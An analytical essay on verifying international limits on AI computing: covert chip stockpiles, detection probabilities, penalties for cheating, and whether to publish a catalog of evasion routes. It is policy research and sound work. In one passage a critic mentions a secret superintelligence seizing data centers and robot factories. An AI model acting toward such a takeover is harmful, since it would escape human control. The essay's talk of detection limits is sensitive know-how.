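In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) gives his team's best guess that an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, so the secret project would have roughly 1/200 of that. If the same slowdown applied to every tenfold reduction, the project would be about 60 times slower, or 18 to 120 times at the ends of the interval. This estimate extrapolates well beyond a single tenfold reduction and ignores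 ideas the project could take from public research. In *Introducing Plan A*, the team calculates that a project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The two best-known numbers, 98.5 percent accounted for and 500,000 H100-equivalents in a covert project, describe projects of different sizes. If 1.5 percent of 200 million H100-equivalents went missing, the cheater would have 3 million, six times as many as in the branch with 500,000. The supplement's range corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million, so within the model 98.5 percent looks cautious and 500,000 fairly optimistic.

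But 98.5 percent is optimistic compared with other evidence. Epoch AI has traced only about 78 percent of existing chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough ceiling of a million hidden chips would be about 5 percent of the present stock. Governments could demand records that Epoch AI cannot see, so they should be able to trace more chips, but nobody has shown that they could reduce the unexplained share to 1.5 percent.

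Larsen writes that many members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. They would like better ways to limit what a cheater could gain through distillation. They assume that the parties can eventually agree on whether they have made it impossible to steal weights. Most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

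The model's result is reassuring only because Plan A would permit projects much larger than the secret one. At 40 percent utilization, the secret project's 500,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 58 days, so within two months it would exceed every training limit in the proposals by Aguirre, Miotti and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues.

### If everyone else has stopped

After the scenario's release, one critic asked why governments should not simply destroy the AI chips and the machines that make them. AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project would then matter more. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage over a world full of monitored data centers, but if everyone else had stopped, it might use the 2030s to make its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient. By 2040 it could be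 a few years from automating AI research.

The critic disagreed. He thought spies would probably discover such a project, putting the chance at over 70 percent, and that countries that had just destroyed their own chip industries would be willing to bomb it. As he understood it, AI chips also mostly fail after about five years. If a fifth of them failed each year, only about 11,000 of 100,000 chips would still work after a decade, unless the project found replacements. Finally, he argued that a secret superintelligence would have less to seize in a world without the large data centers and robot factories that it could try to take over under Plan A.

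Another participant doubted that fear of AI would stop governments from cheating. Each side could still gain by having a somewhat stronger AI than its rival, so fear might lead them to set a lower limit and then break it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as payoff. One measure is the cheater's share of the world's AI computing, which a halt in AI development raises from a fraction of 1 percent to nearly all of it. Another is what the cheater could do with its lead, which chip failures and the lack of robots reduce. AI Futures Project says the answer is not obvious either way. Each catalog entry should therefore give a route's payoff separately for an agreement that halts AI development and for one that only slows it.

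### Are the scores worth having?

Some arms control experts would object that these scores encourage worst-case thinking. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) advises AI researchers to avoid it. Panda and McKeon, both nuclear specialists, observe that governments find it harder to set aside worst cases as the stakes rise, and that fear of a Soviet first strike never stopped influencing American planning. A catalog of cheating routes is a list of worst cases, and readers may forget how much luck each one would require.

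This objection is right about what a cheater cannot control, such as whether a foreign spy recruits one of its engineers, but less so about what it can, such as the building, the staff and the date. Analysts should assume that the cheater chooses these well, and use ordinary probabilities for the rest.

Verifiers also do not need perfect security, because, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out, the risk of exposure can deter a party that wants to keep its cheating secret. In the worked example, a party has about a 5 percent chance of being caught before it finishes a 10^25 run, so the penalty would have to be about 19 times the expected gain to deter it. For the 10^26 run, the penalty would have to be only 2.4 times the gain. Verifiers might also find the site after training ended, and with a 50 percent chance each year, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding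 it within three years. That helps only if other countries could still punish a party that had the finished model, which is doubtful if the model is a superintelligence. Worst-case thinking is therefore more reasonable for that one outcome than it was for small nuclear tests.

A second worry is that the estimates look more precise than they are. The worked example gives a 58 percent chance of finishing a run unseen, but it assumes a 50 percent yearly risk of detection, which nobody has measured. Officials might quote the 58 percent and forget the assumption. The 1963 inspection dispute suggests that governments would in any case decide politically how much risk to accept.

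Arms control researchers have nevertheless started to quantify verification. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how intensive the verification of past agreements was, and draws lessons for AI. Intensity is easier to measure than detectability because the text of a treaty shows what inspectors may do, whereas successful cheating goes unrecorded. But even very intrusive verification could miss the route that a cheater used.

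Koopmanschap and Barten rate each method as working, partly working or failing at four sizes of site, without assigning probabilities. They look for the "enforcement breaking point", the size below which a policy stops being effective. Using ratings requires weaker claims than using probabilities, and the ratings are enough to decide which sites satellites should search for. They cannot show whether three partly effective methods are good enough together.

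The best reason to use numbers is that readers can change them and see whether a conclusion still holds. In the worked example, a run of 10^24 FLOP almost always finishes undetected whether the yearly risk of detection is 20 or 90 percent, so that conclusion doesn't need a precise estimate. Over the same range, the chance that a 10^26 FLOP run finishes undetected varies from 16 to 84 percent, so nobody should base a decision on the middle figure of 58 percent. Printing the range beside each score shows this difference, which words such as "unlikely" can hide.

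The remaining objection is that a public catalog would help cheaters. Scores may be more useful to them than descriptions, because a table of detection limits shows how small a site has to be to avoid detection. A major government could probably work out most of this itself. A company or a small country might learn more, though it would have fewer ways to use the information.

Cankaya published his verification system as a working draft so that outsiders could read and correct it. Rahman's study of dispersed training revealed a gap in the draft treaty, which his colleagues then narrowed. Publishing such a gap is harder to justify when no countermeasure exists.

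Researchers already withhold some information. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems for the three hardware layers but none for whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, partly because their research is unclassified. This division is sensible because engineers need to know which devices they still have to build, while a public list of ways to silence witnesses would mostly help the people trying to silence them. A catalog could follow the practice of computer security researchers, who often report a flaw to a program's maker and publish the details after a fix is ready. Governments would have to agree on who received the early warning, since the party best able to close a route might also be the most tempted to use it.
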